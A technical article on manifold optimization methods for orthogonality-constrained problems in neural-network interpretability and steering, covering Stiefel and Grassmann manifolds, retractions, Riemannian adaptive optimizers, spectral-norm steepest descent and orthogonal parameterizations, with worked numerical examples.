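# Manifold optimization methods for orthogonality-constrained interpretability and steering problems

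## Orthogonality constraints and the interpretability problems that use them

Manifold optimization minimizes a function over a smooth curved set, such as the surface of a sphere, instead of over all of ordinary space. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, and steering research changes those outputs by editing the network's internal state as it runs. In both fields, the curved set usually consists of matrices whose columns are mutually perpendicular and have length one. Many methods learn such a matrix by gradient descent, but an ordinary gradient step generally leaves the columns neither perpendicular nor of unit length. Several remedies exist, and the choice among them depends on what a method constrains and why.

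### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

A language model turns each input token (a word or part of a word) into a list of d numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer and position is a hidden state h, a vector in the d-dimensional activation space. BERT-base has d = 768 and Llama 2 7B has d = 4096. A direction is a vector x of length one, and xᵀh measures how far h extends along it. A k-dimensional subspace consists of all linear combinations of k linearly independent directions.

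Directions matter because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as h = c₁ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) documents good evidence for some features and contrary evidence for others. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (small linear models trained to predict a property from activations) distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy, but black from white with only 62–75%. Days of the week form a circle in activation space, and a circle spans a plane, so a method for finding such a feature should look for a two-dimensional subspace rather than a single direction.

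### Why require orthonormality

Vectors are orthonormal when they are mutually perpendicular and each has length one. If k of them form the columns of a d×k matrix X, the condition is XᵀX = I.

When X is square, multiplying by it preserves every length and angle, because (Xh)ᵀ(Xg) = hᵀXᵀXg = hᵀg, and multiplying by its transpose undoes the change. Some objectives become meaningless without this property. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) minimizes the distance between neighbouring activations after a learned change of basis. If the matrix were unconstrained, optimization would drive that distance to zero by shrinking every activation to the origin.

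Orthonormality also prevents duplicates. If a researcher trains eight steering vectors, each to produce the largest possible change in a model's output, all eight can converge on the same vector unless they are constrained to be perpendicular to each other.

Finally, orthonormal directions split an activation into parts that sum back to it. With P = XXᵀ, the hidden state is h = Ph + (I − P)h, where the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of h. If the directions overlap, adding the projections onto each one counts the shared part twice. For example, h = (1, 0) has components 1 and 0.6 along the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and adding the corresponding projections gives (1.36, 0.48) instead of h.

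None of this shows that a network's own features are perpendicular. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared what different constraints can recover from recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They learned a matrix that maps the hidden state into a block for one task, a block for another and a remainder. They then set one block to zero at every time step, mapped the state back, and scored how selectively this impaired the intended task. For one pair of unrelated tasks, in networks with tanh activations, selecting individual neurons scored 0.00, a learned reordering of neurons 0.08, an orthogonal matrix 0.37, and a general invertible matrix with a bound on how unevenly it could stretch space 0.47. In networks with softplus activations, the orthogonal matrix scored slightly higher than the invertible one, at 0.73 against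 0.70. Rotation therefore recovered most of the separable structure in these small networks, though in the tanh case the orthogonality constraint excluded some of it.

Superposition complicates the use of orthogonality constraints in language models, which can store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. At most d nonzero vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that the linear representation hypothesis does not supply a unique orthogonal direction for every concept. Huang and Hahn trained a toy model to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, features within a group overlapped, while the two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces of five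 dimensions each. If real models behave similarly, it is safer to assume perpendicular subspaces for independently varying quantities than perpendicular directions for individual features.

The fact that two learned directions are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence of anything, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Lee and colleagues recount how this observation weakened earlier claims about the geometry of separable concepts. In 4096 dimensions, the cosine between two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

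Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on the choice of inner product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a general invertible change of coordinates preserves subspaces but not angles. Some parts of a transformer allow such a change without affecting what the model computes. For example, an attention head compares positions through dot products between query vectors and key vectors. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix Λ and the key weights by the inverse transpose of Λ leaves the model's function exactly the same, but can change the angles among the head's queries. Orthogonality among those queries therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model happens to have. The same change leaves the residual stream (the running total to which each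 layer adds its output) untouched, so an orthogonality constraint is easier to justify there, although using the ordinary dot product is still a choice.

### The constraint sets and their dimensions

Four sets of matrices or subspaces cover nearly all the cases.

- The orthogonal group O(d) contains all d×d matrices Q with QᵀQ = I.
- The rotation group SO(d) contains the members of O(d) with determinant +1.
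- The Stiefel manifold St(d,k) contains all d×k matrices X with XᵀX = I. For k = 1 it is the unit sphere, and for k = d it is O(d).
- The Grassmann manifold Gr(d,k) contains all k-dimensional subspaces of d-dimensional space, whatever basis describes them.

A point of Gr(d,k) is a subspace with many orthonormal bases. If X is one of them, then so is XQ for every k×k orthogonal Q. All of these bases give the same projector P = XXᵀ, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so each subspace has exactly one projector. *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook* (Bendokat, Zimmermann and Absil, 2020) uses this fact to link O(d), St(d,k) and Gr(d,k). Keeping only the first k columns of a matrix in O(d) gives a point X of St(d,k), and forming XXᵀ then discards the choice of basis and gives a point of Gr(d,k).

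The dimension of a set is the number of free parameters needed to describe a small movement within it. Near the identity, a d×d orthogonal matrix is the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A), whose d(d−1)/2 entries above the diagonal are free, so the orthogonal group has dimension d(d−1)/2. A d×k matrix X has dk entries, and XᵀX = I imposes k(k+1)/2 independent equations because XᵀX is symmetric, so the Stiefel manifold has dimension dk − k(k+1)/2. The Grassmann manifold treats all orthonormal bases of the same subspace as one point, which removes the k(k−1)/2 dimensions of rotation within that subspace, leaving k(d−k).

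| Set | Dimension | For d = 4096, k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O(d) and SO(d) | d(d−1)/2 | 8,386,560 |
| St(d,k) | dk − k(k+1)/2 | 32,732 |
| Gr(d,k) | k(d−k) | 32,704 |

Learning a whole rotation takes about 256 times as many parameters as learning eight columns. The Stiefel and Grassmann versions differ by only 28 parameters, and the choice between them matters much more for what a result means than for memory.

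Optimization researchers worked out this geometry well before interpretability researchers had a use for it. *The Geometry of Algorithms with Orthogonality Constraints* (Edelman, Arias and Smith, 1998) built on Smith's earlier work to derive Newton and conjugate gradient methods for the Stiefel and Grassmann manifolds in the language of numerical linear algebra. The textbook *Optimization Algorithms on Matrix Manifolds* (Absil, Mahony and Sepulchre, 2008) extended the treatment to line-search and trust-region methods, and to retractions, which map a step back onto the constraint set.

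### Four kinds of problem

Most interpretability and steering methods with an orthogonality constraint take one of four forms. In the formulas, L and ℓ are losses, E is an average over inputs, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X.

**Rotating a basis.** The method looks for new axes along which the activations h₁, …, h_N are easier to interpret:

min over R ∈ O(d) of L(Rh₁, …, Rh_N)

The loss might reward coordinates that are mostly zero, or blocks of coordinates that vary independently, as in Huang and Hahn's neighbor distance minimization.

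**Finding a subspace.** The method looks for the part of the activation space that carries one variable. It replaces the component of a hidden state h_b inside a candidate subspace with the component from another input's hidden state h_s, runs the rest of the model, and compares the output with the one that a hypothesis predicts:

min over X ∈ St(d,k) of E L(h_b + XXᵀ(h_s − h_b))

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which has this form when it targets a single variable.

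**Training perpendicular probes.** Each of k probes predicts its own property yⱼ from its own direction, with a free scale aⱼ and offset bⱼ:

min over X ∈ St(d,k), a, b of Σⱼ E ℓⱼ(aⱼxⱼᵀh + bⱼ, yⱼ)

**Choosing perpendicular steering vectors.** A steering vector is one that a researcher adds to activations at run time to change a model's behaviour. With strengths αⱼ, and with Lⱼ measuring how far the steered output falls from the j-th target behaviour:

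min over X ∈ St(d,k) of Σⱼ E Lⱼ(h + αⱼxⱼ)

### Matching the constraint set to the loss

An orthogonality-constrained problem should be posed on the smallest manifold that preserves every distinction affecting the loss. Edelman and colleagues give the test for a d×k matrix X with orthonormal columns. If F(X) = F(XQ) for every k×k orthogonal Q, the loss F depends only on the subspace spanned by X's columns, and the problem belongs on the Grassmann manifold. Otherwise, it belongs on the Stiefel manifold.

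The subspace-finding loss depends only on the subspace that X spans, because X enters it only through XXᵀ. A researcher can still solve the problem over all of O(d), using the first k rows of an orthogonal matrix R as the basis, and Geiger and colleagues did learn a full orthogonal matrix. This does not make the answer wrong, but with d = 4096 and k = 8, 8,353,856 of the 8,386,560 directions in which R can move leave the loss unchanged. The size of the matrix also limited Geiger and colleagues' experiment on BERT, where they searched the hidden state of a single token because a rotation across all tokens would have been too large. Choosing too small a set is a worse mistake than choosing too large a one, because it treats two matrices with different losses as the same point.

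The probe loss changes when X is multiplied by a rotation. If one column predicts tense and another predicts number, the rotation turns both into mixtures that predict neither well. Because the loss depends on the individual columns, the constraint set is the Stiefel manifold.

Free parameters elsewhere in the model can change whether a problem depends on the individual columns of an orthonormal matrix or only on their span. *GeoERM* (Chen and Feng, 2025) fits linear predictors for several related tasks, a setting close to probing, although its data are not model activations. It writes each task's coefficients as Aθ, where A has orthonormal columns and θ is a short vector of free weights, and adds a penalty in which A appears only as AAᵀ. Replacing A with AQ and θ with Qᵀθ, for any orthogonal Q, changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so after minimizing over θ, the problem depends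 only on the span of A. *GeoERM* still optimizes over the Stiefel manifold, which is valid but larger than necessary. The same would be true of a set of probes with a shared linear readout, but not of probes that each use a single column.

For steering, the right manifold depends on the edit. Adding αx to an activation depends on the particular vector x, including its sign. Erasing a direction replaces h with h − xxᵀh, which is the same for x and −x, so only the line through x matters. Yao and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who study how chat models refuse requests and use the same difference of means as a vector to add in one experiment and as a direction to erase in another. The vector and the line are still different mathematical objects, even though both edits succeed. A method that learns k directions to erase together should work on the Grassmann manifold, and one that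 learns k separate vectors to add should work on the Stiefel manifold.

Rotating a basis usually requires the full orthogonal group O(d), because a penalty that rewards sparse coordinates changes under almost any further rotation. According to Yao and colleagues' analysis of dictionary learning, a coordinatewise sparsity penalty is unchanged only by signed permutations, which reorder the axes and flip their signs. There are finitely many of these, so accounting for them does not reduce the dimension of the search space. Losses on blocks of coordinates are an intermediate case. A Euclidean distance within a block does not change when the block rotates internally, so the smallest adequate search space is a flag manifold, the set of ordered splits of the space into perpendicular subspaces. Using it reduces the number of parameters only slightly unless one of the blocks is large. For 64 blocks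 of 64 coordinates in 4096 dimensions, internal rotations account for 129,024 parameters, about 1.5% of the total, so optimizing over O(d) is a reasonable simplification.

### The two pieces of the orthogonal group

O(d) consists of two disconnected pieces, the rotations SO(d) and the matrices that also contain a reflection. Taking determinants of QᵀQ = I gives det(Q)² = 1, so det(Q) is either +1 or −1. The determinant varies continuously with the matrix, so it cannot jump between these values along a continuous path. Any method that moves continuously through O(d) therefore stays in the piece where it starts, and one that starts at the identity reaches only rotations. *oHC* (2026), which constrains small matrices inside a network's layers to be orthogonal, uses only the rotations.

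Restricting the search to rotations loses nothing for most interpretability objectives. If the best matrix has determinant −1, negating one row produces a rotation, and the loss is unchanged whenever it doesn't depend on that row's sign. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives this argument for independent component analysis (ICA), which rotates standardized data until its coordinates are statistically independent. ICA solutions are fixed only up to the order and sign of the components, as *Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* (2020) explains. Distances within blocks, swaps of whole subspaces and sparsity penalties on absolute values are also unaffected by sign flips.

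The sign of a steering vector is meaningful, but disconnectedness is almost never a problem for steering vectors because St(d,k) is connected whenever k < d. Lezcano Casado (2021), in *Geometric Optimisation on Manifolds with Applications to Deep Learning*, shows that rotations alone can take any point of that manifold to any other. This works because k orthonormal columns can always be extended to a full d×d orthogonal matrix. If its determinant is −1, negating one of the added columns makes it +1 without changing the first k.

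The remaining case is the full square problem with a loss that depends on sign, such as one that rewards non-negative coordinates or one that matches each rotated axis to a fixed axis in another model. A method confined to one piece can then miss the best solution. The simplest safeguard is to run the optimization twice, negating one row of the starting matrix the second time, and keep the better result.

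## Riemannian gradient descent: tangent gradients and retractions

Riemannian gradient descent satisfies the constraint XᵀX = I at every step. It moves X in a direction that respects the constraint to first order, then corrects the small error that remains. One iteration on a d×k matrix X goes as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G, the d×k matrix of partial derivatives of the loss, by backpropagation.
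2. Project G onto the tangent space: ξ = G − X·sym(XᵀG), where sym(M) = (M + Mᵀ)/2.
3. Multiply by the learning rate η to get the step Z = −ηξ.
4. Apply a retraction, which turns X + Z into a nearby matrix with orthonormal columns.

The tangent space at X consists of the directions in which X can move while keeping the constraint to first order. Expanding (X + Z)ᵀ(X + Z) gives I + (XᵀZ + ZᵀX) + ZᵀZ. The bracketed term is the first-order change, so Z is tangent exactly when XᵀZ + ZᵀX = 0, that is, when XᵀZ is skew-symmetric. Every tangent direction has the form Z = XA + X⊥B, where the columns of X⊥ complete X to a full orthogonal matrix, A is a k×k skew-symmetric matrix and B is any (d−k)×k matrix. The XA term rotates the columns of X within their span, and the X⊥B term changes the span. The projection in step 2 removes only the part of G that would change the columns' lengths or the angles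 between them.

Weight decay adds a multiple of X to the gradient. As Guerrero (2026) notes in *Directions That Don't Drift*, the projection removes this term completely because X − X·sym(XᵀX) = 0, so weight decay has no effect on an orthonormal matrix.

### One step by hand

When k = 1 and d = 2, the constraint set is the unit circle. Suppose we want the unit vector x that maximizes xᵀAx, where A = diag(3, 1). If A is a covariance matrix, this is the direction of greatest variance. The maximum is 3, at x = (1, 0). To follow the convention of minimizing a loss, we minimize −½xᵀAx.

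Start from x = (0.6, 0.8), where the objective is 1.72. The ordinary gradient is G = −Ax = (−1.8, −0.8). Its component along x is xᵀG = −1.72, and subtracting that component gives the Riemannian gradient:

ξ = (−1.8, −0.8) + 1.72 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.768, 0.576)

With a learning rate of 0.5, the step leads to (0.6 + 0.384, 0.8 − 0.288) = (0.984, 0.512). The retraction divides this vector by its length, 1.109, and returns about (0.887, 0.462). The objective rises to about 2.57.

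Normalizing after an ordinary gradient step, without the projection, also gives a unit vector, but a worse one. The step leads to (1.5, 1.2), which normalizes to (0.781, 0.625), with an objective of 2.22. This step is twice as long as the tangent step (0.98 against 0.48) but turns x by only 14.5 degrees, against 25.6. Most of the step is along x, and normalization undoes that part. Bernstein (2025), in Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, gives this as the reason for stepping in the tangent space, where the learning rate controls how far the parameters move.

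### Two inner products, two gradients

The Riemannian gradient is the direction of steepest ascent, which depends on how we measure the length of a step. The formula in step 2 uses the Euclidean inner product, under which a tangent direction XA + X⊥B has squared length ‖A‖² + ‖B‖², the sum of all squared entries. Edelman and colleagues object that this counts each free number in A twice, once above the diagonal and once below it. Their canonical inner product, tr(Z₁ᵀ(I − ½XXᵀ)Z₂), gives the squared length ½‖A‖² + ‖B‖². The gradient then becomes G − XGᵀX, which has the same tilting part as the Euclidean gradient but twice the rotating part.

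The choice between the Euclidean and canonical gradients hardly matters for two of the four interpretability problems. In subspace finding, rotating the columns of X within their span does not change the loss, so the rotating part of the gradient is zero and the two formulas agree. In basis rotation, X is square and its columns already span the whole space, so the gradient has only a rotating part. The canonical gradient is then twice the Euclidean one, and the learning rate can absorb this factor. The two gradients can differ in direction only when k is between 2 and d − 1 and the loss depends on individual columns, as it does for perpendicular probes and steering vectors.

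The Grassmann projection, G − XXᵀG, is wrong for a loss that changes when the columns of X are rotated within their span, because it deletes the part of the gradient that produces this rotation. An attention head's scores stay the same when its query and key matrices are rotated together, but can change when they are rotated separately. Guerrero reports that applying the projection to each matrix separately would delete about 24% of the tangent gradient.

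### Four retractions

A retraction R maps a point X and a tangent step Z to a new point R(Z) on the constraint set. It must return X when Z = 0 and agree with X + Z to first order. Four retractions are standard. The last two use a d×d skew-symmetric matrix W that satisfies WX = Z, such as W = CXᵀ − XCᵀ with C = Z − ½XXᵀZ.

| Retraction | New point | Main operation besides multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
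| QR | Q factor of X + Z | QR factorization of a d×k matrix |
| Polar | (X + Z)(I + ZᵀZ)^(−1/2) | Inverse square root of a k×k matrix |
| Cayley | (I − ½W)⁻¹(I + ½W)X | Linear solve, d×d or 2k×2k |
| Exponential | exp(W)X | Matrix exponential, d×d or 2k×2k |

Han, Poirion and Takeda (2025), in *Efficient Optimization with Orthogonality Constraint*, put the cost of each at no less than order dk² operations.

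**QR** amounts to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization of the columns of X + Z. It normalizes the first column, subtracts from the second its component along the first, normalizes the result, and so on. An implementation must choose signs so that the triangular factor has a positive diagonal, or columns can flip sign between steps. The result also depends on column order, because the first column keeps its direction while each later column loses its components along the earlier ones.

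The **polar** retraction treats all columns alike and returns the matrix with orthonormal columns closest to X + Z. Because Z is tangent, (X + Z)ᵀ(X + Z) = I + ZᵀZ, so multiplying X + Z on the right by (I + ZᵀZ)^(-1/2) makes its columns orthonormal. The singular value decomposition X + Z = UΣVᵀ gives the same result as UVᵀ. JuliaManifolds, a family of Julia packages, uses this retraction by default on the Stiefel manifold. *A new polar factor retraction on the Stiefel manifold with closed-form inverse* (Jensen and Zimmermann, 2026) presents a variant that makes it easy to recover the step from one point to another.

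**Cayley** multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix built from W. As written, the formula requires solving a d×d system, but W has rank at most 2k. Wen and Yin (2013), in *A Feasible Method for Optimization with Orthogonality Constraints*, exploited this. For a descent step along the canonical gradient, set U = [G, X] and V = [X, −G], both d×2k, so that UVᵀ = GXᵀ − XGᵀ. The new point is

X − ηU(I + (η/2)VᵀU)⁻¹VᵀX

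and the only matrix to invert is 2k×2k. For eight directions in 4096 dimensions, that is 16×16 instead of 4096×4096.

The saving disappears once 2k reaches d, as Li, Li and Todorovic (2020) point out in *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform*. They avoid the inverse by using the fact that the Cayley point Y satisfies Y = X + ½W(X + Y). Starting from Y = X + Z, they substitute Y into the right-hand side twice. This takes only matrix multiplications but leaves a small error in orthonormality. They also limit the step size in proportion to 1/‖W‖ so that repeated substitution would converge.

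**The exponential** follows a geodesic, a curve that continues straight ahead on the manifold. With W as defined above, exp(W)X moves X along a geodesic for the canonical inner product. Han and colleagues give the formula for the Euclidean inner product, which needs one 2k×2k and one k×k matrix exponential.

In the worked example, QR and polar both reduce to normalization and turn x by 25.6 degrees. Cayley turns it by 27.0 degrees and the exponential by 27.5 degrees, which equals the step length of 0.48 in radians. The objective ends at 2.57 for QR and polar, 2.61 for Cayley and 2.63 for the exponential. These differences are small even at this fairly large step size, and they shrink much faster than the step does.

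Numerical drift is a better reason to prefer one retraction over another. Cayley and exponential updates multiply X by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves XᵀX along with any accumulated rounding error. Choromanski, Cheikhi and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Flows and Geometric Optimization on the Orthogonal Group*, report solutions diverging from the constraint set in this way, even in a 16-dimensional problem. QR and the polar retraction computed by SVD orthonormalize X again at each step. A long run with Cayley updates should therefore include an occasional QR step.

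### Carrying momentum between tangent spaces

Momentum methods step along a running average of past gradients, but a direction tangent at one point is generally not tangent at the next. In the worked example, the gradient (−0.768, 0.576) is perpendicular to the starting point, but its inner product with the new point (0.887, 0.462) is −0.415, so it is not tangent there. Reusing it unchanged would push x partly off the circle, and the retraction formulas assume a tangent step.

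The exact remedy is parallel transport, which carries a vector along a geodesic and preserves its length. This requires a lot of computation on the Stiefel manifold, so most implementations project the old momentum onto the new tangent space instead. In the example, projection gives (−0.40, 0.77) and shortens the momentum from 0.96 to 0.87.

Li and colleagues simplify this further with a Cayley update that needs no separate transport step. Because projection is linear, they can add the momentum and the gradient first and project the sum once, which gives the same result as projecting each separately and then adding. *Recursive Gradient Retraction Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization on Stiefel Manifolds* (Yuan, Sun and Yuan, 2026) applies the same principle to more elaborate gradient averages, accumulating them in Euclidean space and projecting them only when taking a step.

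### Why Adam needs changing

Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, divides each entry of the momentum by a running root-mean-square of that entry's past gradients. This is a problem under an orthogonality constraint because the rescaled matrix is usually no longer tangent and its direction depends on the coordinate axes. For example, if the first gradient is (2, 1), Adam divides each entry by its own magnitude and gets (1, 1), which points in a different direction. But if the axes are rotated so that the same gradient lies along the first axis, the division leaves its direction unchanged.

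*A general framework of Riemannian adaptive optimization methods with a convergence analysis* (2024) gives an algorithm that restores tangency by projecting back onto the tangent space after the coordinatewise scaling. The update still depends on the choice of coordinate axes. This could matter in interpretability, where a researcher checking whether a learned direction lines up with individual neurons would not want the optimizer to have favoured those axes.

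Using a single scale for the whole matrix solves both problems. Bécigneul and Ganea (2018), in *Riemannian Adaptive Optimization Methods*, treat a model's parameters as a product of several manifolds and adapt the learning rate across them, with one number for each. The scale for a matrix comes from a running average of its squared gradient norm:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)‖ξ‖²

Dividing by the scalar √v keeps a tangent direction tangent, and rotating the activation space leaves v unchanged. Li and colleagues' Cayley Adam also uses one scale per matrix, though it computes v from the ordinary gradient G. However, with a single scale, the method no longer adapts to differences within the matrix. *Generalizing Adam to Manifolds for Efficiently Training Transformers* (2023) makes this criticism but grants that a single scale speeds up training in some cases.

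Guerrero proves that scaling each column separately also respects rotations of the activation space. Provided that one projects again after scaling, this suits probes and steering vectors, where each column has its own task and one column's gradients may be much larger than the others'. It does not suit subspace finding, because the scales depend on the choice of basis X for the subspace.

The practical benefit of basis independence is unclear. Guerrero constrained the query and key matrices of a small transformer trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. With 10,000 training images, Riemannian Adam with a single scale per attention head was 6.79 percentage points more accurate than AdamW over 12 paired runs. Based on an ablation, Guerrero attributed the gain to making the step independent of the gradient's magnitude, and none of it to the tangent projection or basis independence. Plain Riemannian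 gradient descent with a fixed learning rate gained only 1.97 points, of which 1.69 came from starting with orthonormal matrices. For a new interpretability problem, the step-size rule therefore deserves at least as much attention as the retraction.

### Updating a random part of the rotation

When X is a full d×d rotation, a retraction takes on the order of d³ operations. Han and colleagues' random submanifold descent (RSDM) replaces it with a retraction on a much smaller r×r matrix. At each iteration, the algorithm

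1. draws an r×d matrix P with random orthonormal rows,
2. computes the r×r skew-symmetric gradient ½P(GXᵀ − XGᵀ)Pᵀ,
3. takes a step from the r×r identity along its negative and retracts to get a small orthogonal matrix Y,
4. updates X to X + Pᵀ(Y − I)PX.

This update rotates X within a random r-dimensional subspace and leaves its components perpendicular to that subspace unchanged. Drawing new random rows takes order dkr operations per iteration. Picking r coordinates at random instead takes only order dr², but has weaker worst-case guarantees. With r = 2, picking coordinates reduces to an older method that rotates one pair of coordinates at a time.

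RSDM makes slower progress per step because the small gradient retains, on average, only a fraction r(r−1)/(d(d−1)) of the full squared gradient. For d = 4096 and r = 64, each iteration needs about 64 times fewer operations than a full retraction, but captures only about 1/4,160 of the squared gradient. Each iteration also requires a new G, which for many interpretability losses means running a language model forwards and backwards. RSDM is therefore most useful when G takes little compute, for example when the loss uses only stored activations. It has little benefit for eight columns, since the ordinary retractions already take little compute.

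### Steepest descent under the spectral norm

Another way to measure the size of a step is by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix Z stretches any vector. Muon, a recent optimizer for network weights, is steepest descent under this norm. For a momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ, it steps along −UVᵀ, the negative of M's polar factor. All singular values of this step are equal, whereas an ordinary gradient step moves mostly along the few directions with the largest singular values. For a single vector the two norms are equal, so the only change is that the step has a fixed length.

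Bernstein combined this with the orthogonality constraint and called the result manifold Muon. Each iteration solves

min over Z of tr(GᵀZ), subject to ‖Z‖₂ ≤ η and XᵀZ + ZᵀX = 0

where ‖Z‖₂ is the spectral norm. The two conditions interact, because the polar factor of G is generally not tangent, and projecting it does not generally give the best tangent step. Bernstein's solution introduces a k×k matrix Λ of Lagrange multipliers, improves it by gradient ascent in an inner loop, steps along the negative polar factor of G + 2X(Λ + Λᵀ), and finishes with a polar retraction. In a small test, a network trained for three epochs on CIFAR-10 reached higher accuracy than with AdamW, but each step took longer.

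Later work replaced the inner loop with closed-form updates. Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba (2026), in *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update*, write the tangent step as Z = YX, where Y is a d×d skew-symmetric matrix. They prove that every Z has such a Y with the same spectral norm, so optimizing over Y gives the same optimum as optimizing over Z. For a step of unit size, the best Y is minus the polar factor of ½(MXᵀ − XMᵀ). That matrix has rank at most 2k, so when 2k ≤ d, a QR factorization of [−X, M] reduces the work to computing a 2k×2k polar factor. *iMuon* (2026) obtains a different closed form by bounding the rotating and tilting parts of the step separately.

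None of this machinery is needed for subspace finding. In that case, the Riemannian gradient is perpendicular to every column of X, and so is its polar factor. The polar factor is therefore already tangent and solves the problem exactly. The same holds for a full rotation, because the polar factor of a skew-symmetric matrix is also skew-symmetric. The difficulty arises only when k < d and the loss depends on individual columns.

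Even there, an exact solution may not be worth computing. Yang and Lai (2026), in *Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization*, propose SPEL, which steps along the negative polar factor of the Riemannian gradient, whether or not that direction is tangent, and then applies a polar projection. They tested it on a weighted form of principal component analysis with 32 columns in 512 dimensions, tuning each method's learning rate separately. After 10 seconds of computing, the remaining gap to the optimum was about twice as large for Solonko and colleagues' exact solution as for SPEL, and six times as large for Bernstein's inner loop. Replacing the spectral norm with the Euclidean norm also left a larger gap.

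These results come from one synthetic matrix problem and from training network weights, so they are weak evidence about probes or steering vectors. Even among network weights, the benefit varies by layer. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* tested manifold Muon in pretraining the language model GPT-2. The best configuration constrained the attention layers to be orthonormal and put a different constraint on the other layers, and swapping the two constraints made training diverge. On small datasets, the step could also amplify noise, because its equal singular values make it turn weakly determined directions as fast as well-determined ones.

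### Software

Manopt is a Matlab toolbox for optimization on manifolds, with counterparts in Python and Julia. The Python version, Pymanopt, computes gradients by automatic differentiation and suits problems small enough to evaluate on all the data at once. Geoopt provides Riemannian versions of stochastic gradient descent and Adam as PyTorch optimizers, so it is better suited to a loss that runs through a language model. Lezcano Casado's GeoTorch library instead imposes the constraint by expressing the matrix in terms of unconstrained parameters, so any PyTorch optimizer works unchanged. PyTorch adopted the ideas behind GeoTorch in version 1.9.

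## Parameterizations that are orthogonal by construction

A parameterization writes the matrix as X = φ(θ), where θ is a list of unconstrained numbers and φ is a smooth map whose output always has orthonormal columns. Backpropagation through φ gives the gradient with respect to θ, so Adam or any other ordinary optimizer can update θ without a projection, a retraction or a rule for transporting momentum. However, φ stretches some directions and compresses others, so training can slow down or stall at places where Riemannian descent would not.

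### How a parameterization changes the gradient

Suppose changing θ by a small amount ε moves X by cε in some tangent direction. By the chain rule, the gradient in θ for that direction is c times the Riemannian gradient. φ then scales the gradient step by c again, so X moves c² times as far as it would under Riemannian descent, or 9% as far when c = 0.3. Adam can partly compensate by rescaling small gradients, but only where the compressed directions line up with individual entries of θ.

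As long as c is never zero, this only slows optimization. Lezcano-Casado (2019) proved in *Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* that if φ has a smooth inverse, gradient descent on θ amounts to Riemannian gradient descent under a different inner product. Such a φ therefore adds no stationary points.

If c reaches zero, the optimizer can stop where the original problem still has a downhill direction. This can happen with latitude and longitude on a globe. At the north pole, changing the longitude does not move the point, and changing the latitude moves it only along the current meridian. If the loss slopes at right angles to that meridian, its gradient is zero in both coordinates, although the pole is not a stationary point on the sphere.

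Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022) show in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* that a parameterization φ creates no false stationary point at θ, whatever the loss, exactly when small changes in θ can move X in every tangent direction. Where this condition fails, they construct a linear loss that has a false stationary point at θ. Even then, if φ reaches the whole constraint set, every global minimum over θ gives a global minimum over X.

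The map that keeps the first k columns of a rotation and the map from an orthonormal basis to the subspace it spans both meet the condition everywhere. A researcher can therefore learn a full rotation and use eight of its columns without adding false stationary points, and any that do exist come from how the rotation depends on θ.

### The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix

The exponential parameterization is

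R = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, with Aᵀ = −A

and its free parameters are the d(d−1)/2 entries of A below the diagonal. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, prove that it reaches every rotation.

In a suitable orthonormal basis, A splits into 2×2 blocks with entries θ and −θ off the diagonal, and exp(A) rotates the plane of each block by its angle θ. Each block gives A the eigenvalues iθ and −iθ. If d is odd, one axis is left over, with eigenvalue 0.

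The distortion follows from the derivative of the exponential. When A changes by a small skew-symmetric matrix E, R changes by

R ∫₀¹ exp(−sA) E exp(sA) ds

In the basis of A's eigenvectors, this integral multiplies each entry of E by a single number. For the entry that links eigenvalues iθ₁ and iθ₂, set ω = θ₁ − θ₂. The number is ∫₀¹ exp(−isω) ds, and its magnitude is

|sin(ω/2) / (ω/2)|

This is 1 at ω = 0, 0.64 at π, 0.30 at 3π/2 and zero at 2π.

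Two eigenvalues can differ by 2π without any plane making a full turn, because the eigenvalues come in pairs. Two planes turned by θ₁ and θ₂ have eigenvalues ±iθ₁ and ±iθ₂, so the differences include θ₁ + θ₂. Four independent directions mix the two planes, and two of them have ω = θ₁ + θ₂. For these two, the factor is 0.64 when both planes have turned by 90°, 0.30 at 135° and zero at 180°.

The zero arises because turning both planes of a four-dimensional space by half a turn gives −I, however the space is split into two planes. Changing the split therefore changes A but not R. The resulting stationary point is a saddle rather than a false minimum, because changing the split and the angle together can move R either way along the missing directions. Noise in the gradient will eventually push the optimizer off the saddle.

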